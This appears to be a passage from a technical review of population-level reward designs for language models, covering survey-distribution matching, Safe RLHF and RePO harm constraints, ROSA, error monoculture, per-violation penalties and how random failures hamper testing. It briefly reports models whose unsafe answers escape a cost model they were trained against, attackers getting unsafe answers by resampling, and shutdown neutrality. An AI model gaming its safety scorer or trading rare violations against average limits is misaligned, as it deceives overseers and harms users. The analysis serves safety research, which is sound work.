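To match a distribution, the reward generally has to depend on what the model currently does. Suppose 70% of people answer A to a survey question and 30% answer B. If each answer earns the logarithm of its target share, A earns −0.36 and B earns −1.20, so training favours always answering A. Subtracting the logarithm of the model's own share fixes this:

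reward = log(target share) − log(model's share).

If the model answers A 90% of the time, A gets a reward of −0.25 and B gets 1.10, so B becomes more likely. Both rewards are zero when the model answers A 70% of the time.

*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains with GRPO and rewards each answer with the logarithm of its probability under a target distribution, which it computes in a separate step. As the survey example shows, a target that does not change with the policy would not be enough by itself, because the model could maximize its reward by always giving the answer most likely under the target.

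This problem probably affected the survey experiments by Gao and colleagues that used plain GRPO with groups of two. In that setup, GRPO cancels the penalty for matching the other answer and leaves only the incentive to give popular answers. Team-GRPO, which keeps the penalty, had a lower error at every checkpoint of every training run.

When a designer knows the target shares for each question, they may not need a batch reward. Nelson Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used supervised learning to move a small Llama model's probabilities towards the recorded shares of human answers. For example, on a question about how high a priority the US government should give to education spending, the four options had shares of 54%, 34%, 8% and 4%. Jo measured how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of options, to turn the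 model's distribution into the human one. On questions not used in training, this distance averaged 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards. Choosing the best single sampling temperature reduced it only to 0.17.

A batch reward is more useful when a program can recognise a property in a finished text, such as the gender of a biography's subject, but nobody can say how likely each word should be. However, a model could meet an overall target of half women and still follow a stereotype, by writing about a woman whenever the prompt mentions a nurse and about a man whenever it mentions an engineer. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the target separately to each group of rollouts from the same prompt.

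Someone also has to choose the target. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with survey results from many countries. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86, but every model's score differed significantly between countries, and no model matched them all. A model that matches real opinion will also reproduce any prejudice in that opinion.

Describing a demographic group in the prompt takes less effort, but *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that it did not consistently help. In one test, Claude 3.5's alignment score was 66.2 with a basic prompt and 65.4 with demographic details. Calibrating the model's distribution against real survey data raised the score to 85.2. This makes the model more useful for surveys, but it does not change how the model answers a single user, because the correction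 is applied afterwards.

### Keeping average harm below a limit

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, applies constrained reinforcement learning to language models. One model scores how helpful each answer is, and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximises average helpfulness while trying to keep the average harm score below a limit. A moving average of recent harm scores determines how heavily training penalises harm, so the reward for one answer depends on the model's earlier answers. The penalty weight can oscillate, as it can in the robot tasks described earlier.

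Designers limit the average cost of responses because limiting the cost of each one is harder. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that it is difficult to make a neural network keep the cost of every possible response below the threshold.

The drawback is that very safe answers can make up for unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, any cost above zero is unsafe, and a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the limit even though its second answer is unsafe.

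The method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, and their positive average of 2.5 reveals the unsafe answer. Training optimises safe answers only for helpfulness and applies the penalty only to unsafe ones. The penalty weight still depends on past violations, but a safe answer can no longer offset an unsafe one.

The researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. To measure the share of safe answers, they used the cost model on one set of prompts and GPT-4 on another.

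| Model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

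The cost model underestimates how many of the RePO models' answers are unsafe, because RePO trained against it. GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of them unsafe. The comparison between methods is more informative, and RePO did better according to both the cost model and GPT-4. Another experiment started with a model that already satisfied the average limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make it any safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

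Other successors address different weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF cannot guarantee that the trained model keeps average cost within its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. This guarantee still permits safety compensation because it covers only the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

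A limit on the average makes more sense for quantities that add up, such as the money an agent spends or the number of times it interrupts someone to ask for help. Spending less on one task makes up for spending more on another, but a harmless answer to one user does not undo the harm of giving dangerous instructions to another.

### Hedging when the reward is uncertain

A designer may not know which reward is right because the prompt is ambiguous, people disagree about what makes a good answer, or the model that scores answers may be wrong. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that varied behaviour is a rational response to this uncertainty. Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over several reward functions and scores sets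 of answers.

Suppose a user wants either A or B, and both are equally likely. One reward function pays 1 for A and nothing for B, and the other does the reverse. Averaging the two functions gives each answer 0.5, so training has no reason to prefer any split. ROSA instead works as follows:

1. Sample a set of answers from the policy.
2. Find the highest reward in the set under each reward function.
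3. Average these highest rewards, weighted by the probability of each function.

With sets of two, a pair of As scores 0.5 and a pair with one of each scores 1. A policy that always answers A therefore averages 0.5. A policy that chooses evenly produces a mixed pair half the time and averages 0.75, the highest possible average.

Each answer's credit is the set's score minus its score without that answer. If both answers are A, removing one doesn't change the score, so neither gets credit. In a mixed pair, each gets 0.5. ROSA therefore discourages repetition much as a frequency penalty does, but it gives no credit for an unusual answer that scores badly under every reward function.

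GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, if the reward functions are equally likely and each favours a different answer, the best policy chooses those answers equally often, whatever the size of the set. If the probabilities are unequal, the best policy depends on the size of the set. For example, if the user wants A with probability 80%, their formula gives a best policy that answers A 80% of the time for sets of two, 61% for sets of four and 55% for sets of eight.

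This variety is worse for someone who sees only one answer. A policy that always answers A satisfies 80% of such users, while the best policy for sets of two satisfies 68% and the best for sets of eight satisfies 53%. GX-Chen and colleagues say that ROSA produces diversity without sacrificing expected reward, which is true in the equal case but not here. The method suits users who can compare several answers and pick one.

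The experiments tested three kinds of uncertainty:

- **Opposite preferences.** A small model produced sequences of whole numbers. One reward function favoured numbers that matched the last number of the prompt in being odd or even, and the other favoured the opposite. The average reward was always zero, so ordinary training had no effect. ROSA taught the model to produce both kinds of answer.
- **Different preferred lengths.** Four reward functions each paid for correct maths solutions within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training led mostly to solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA led to solutions in all four ranges, with the same overall accuracy.
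- **Unreliable judges.** Gemma 2B trained on maths problems that each had eight judges, of which only six, three or one rewarded the right answer. ROSA was more robust than ordinary training. It also did better than two cautious methods, one of which used the lowest of the eight rewards while the other subtracted a measure of the judges' disagreement.

Models trained with unreliable judges also had a higher pass@k with ROSA on the 2025 AIME problems, which they had not trained on, but pass@k favours models that spread their guesses. ROSA also needs at least one candidate reward function to be right, so considering every judge's opinion does not help if they all share a mistake.

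Another problem arises if some answers could do serious harm. ROSA counts only the best reward in each set, so it can ignore a harmful answer's low reward when the set also contains a harmless answer. Suppose action X earns 1 under one reward function and −100 under another that is equally likely, while action Y always earns 0. The average reward for X is −49.5, so X should never be chosen as a single action. But a set that contains both earns 1 from X under the first function and 0 from Y under the second, so including X appears to be an improvement.

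Maximising ROSA's score leads to X about 1% of the time with sets of two and 34% of the time with sets of eight. If people review the whole set and can reject X, this may be acceptable. If an agent carries out each action it samples, the designer should remove actions like X before scoring the sets, or use a rule that gives more weight to the worst case.

### Avoiding the same mistake in every copy

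Asking ten people for advice is useful partly because they make different mistakes, while ten copies of one model may all make the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) recounts an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that if many institutions use the same model, their errors coincide and they lose the benefit of having many decision-makers. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the problem with agents that forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between the errors of two agents that used the same model averaged 0.68. If ρ is this correlation, N agents are worth about

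N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so ten agents were worth about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

Using different models does not fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors also correlate between models and that more accurate models make similar mistakes. However, Nathanael Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. For example, two models that both answer easy questions correctly will agree often without sharing any flaw.

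No study appears to have directly tested whether a diversity reward reduces shared errors. The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, whose batch penalty made a model's answers more varied on maths problems it could not solve. Copies of such a model would still get these problems wrong, but they would be less likely to give the same wrong answer, which could help an overseer notice that they are guessing.

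A simple calculation shows what randomness alone could achieve. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and ten copies of a model answer each question independently:

| Accuracy on easy and hard questions | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Chance that all ten copies are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.64 | 17% |
| 70% and 30% | 50% | 0.16 | 1.4% |

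More randomness makes it much less likely that every copy fails on the same question, but it adds no knowledge. A majority vote of the ten copies would still tend to be right on the easy questions and wrong on the hard ones, so voting would not raise average accuracy in any row. For voting to help, the copies would need to know different things or reason in different ways. Separately trained models in an archive might differ in these ways. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which studies the theoretical limits of reducing joint errors, notes that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

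Shared errors are also not always the most important consideration. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question the common worry that using a single algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion, in which a job applicant rejected by one employer's model is rejected everywhere.

In the table, the chance that all ten copies are right and the chance that all ten are wrong fall at the same rate. Randomness therefore helps when only one copy needs to succeed, as in a search for a proof, but hurts when every copy must succeed.

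### Rules that must hold every time

A developer may want a model never to help with a biological weapon or delete a user's files without permission. Population-level rewards control how often things happen, and a low rate can still mean many violations:

| Rate of the behaviour | Batches of 64 in which it is absent | Occurrences in ten million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 10,000 |
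| 0.01% | 99.4% | 1,000 |

A frequency penalty is weakest when the behaviour is rare. If the penalty equals the forbidden answer's share of the batch, a forbidden answer that appears once in a batch of 64 loses less than 0.02. Suppose the forbidden answer would otherwise earn 0.1 more than a permitted one, perhaps because users like it. Training on individual rewards in large batches then settles where the penalty equals that advantage, so the model gives the forbidden answer 10% of the time.

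A penalty that applies in full to each violation works better. If every forbidden answer loses 1, its reward is 0.9 lower than a permitted answer's, however rare it is, so the best rate is zero. A limit on the average rate has a similar weakness to the frequency penalty. If the limit is 1% and the behaviour increases reward, the best policy produces it 1% of the time.

Novelty and diversity bonuses can encourage violations, because a violation the model has never tried before earns the largest bonus. Designers can avoid this by giving the bonus only to permitted answers. The model can then vary its behaviour among acceptable options while still receiving the full penalty for each violation, as under GAPO's reward.

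A per-episode penalty does not guarantee compliance either, because it cannot directly discourage a behaviour that never appears in a batch. Developers therefore need to use red teaming to look for prompts that provoke violations. For the most serious rules, they also need safeguards outside the model, such as software that blocks file deletion unless the user confirms it.

### When randomness makes a model harder to test

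Suppose two models each give an unsafe answer in 1% of episodes. The first has a 1% chance of doing so on every prompt. The second always does so on 1% of prompts and never on the others. If a developer tries 100 different prompts once each, both models have about a 63% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer.

The difference appears when the developer investigates. The second model will repeat its mistake whenever it gets the same prompt, so the developer can study the failure and check whether a fix works. The first will probably answer safely the next time, so the developer would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again, or about 30,000 if the failure rate were 0.01%.

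Deliberate randomness also helps an attacker who can try repeatedly. An attacker who sends the first model the same request 300 times will probably get an unsafe answer. Repeating a request doesn't help against the second model, so the attacker has to find one of the prompts that it answers unsafely.

None of this matters much if every option is acceptable. A model that picks evenly from a list of baby names is unpredictable in each episode, but no choice is harmful, and a developer can accurately predict how often it will pick each name overall. The same applies to neutrality about shutdown, as long as both shutdown times are safe.

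Unpredictability can be useful against an opponent. If a model uses a fixed rule to choose which transactions to check for fraud, criminals can learn which ones it ignores. Choosing at random prevents this, because any transaction might be checked. The developer should still make the model respond consistently to the fraud it detects, since randomness there would serve no purpose.

### Do trained rates carry over to new settings?

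A model's overall rate of harmful answers can change with the mix of prompts, even if the model's behaviour does not. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of medical questions and never to anything else. If medical questions make up 10% of the training prompts, the overall rate is 1%. If they make up half of the prompts after release, the rate rises to 5%. A developer who wants to predict the rate in use therefore needs separate measurements for different kinds of prompt.

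The model may also behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This evidence is about alignment training in general, not rewards for particular rates.

The experiments by Nelson Jo are closer to the question, although they used supervised learning. Training on some survey questions improved the match to human opinion on new questions from the same survey collection. How well this transferred to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. Training on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud* unexpectedly removed the model's creative ability. A developer who trains a model to match one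 distribution should therefore also test it on seemingly unrelated tasks.

Population-level rewards have a mixed record of generalising beyond the training tasks. The effect of GAPO's training on lists carried over to open prompts, but the neutrality that DReST taught carried over only partly to scenarios in which a model could give something up to influence shutdown.

Other alignment training has carried over well to new settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress. Nobody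 has built comparable tests for whether a trained rate holds in new settings.

What a model learns may depend on more than the reward. Researchers at Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching the principles behind it could be more effective. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values.

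A reward for an even split is ambiguous in the same way. A model could learn that it should have no preference between the options, that users like variety, or merely that it should randomise when a prompt contains a list. All three would get the same reward in training but would lead to different behaviour when an agent faces the same choice midway through a long task. A developer could try training a model on documents that explain the intended principle before applying the reward, then compare its choices in such tasks with those of a model trained with the reward alone.
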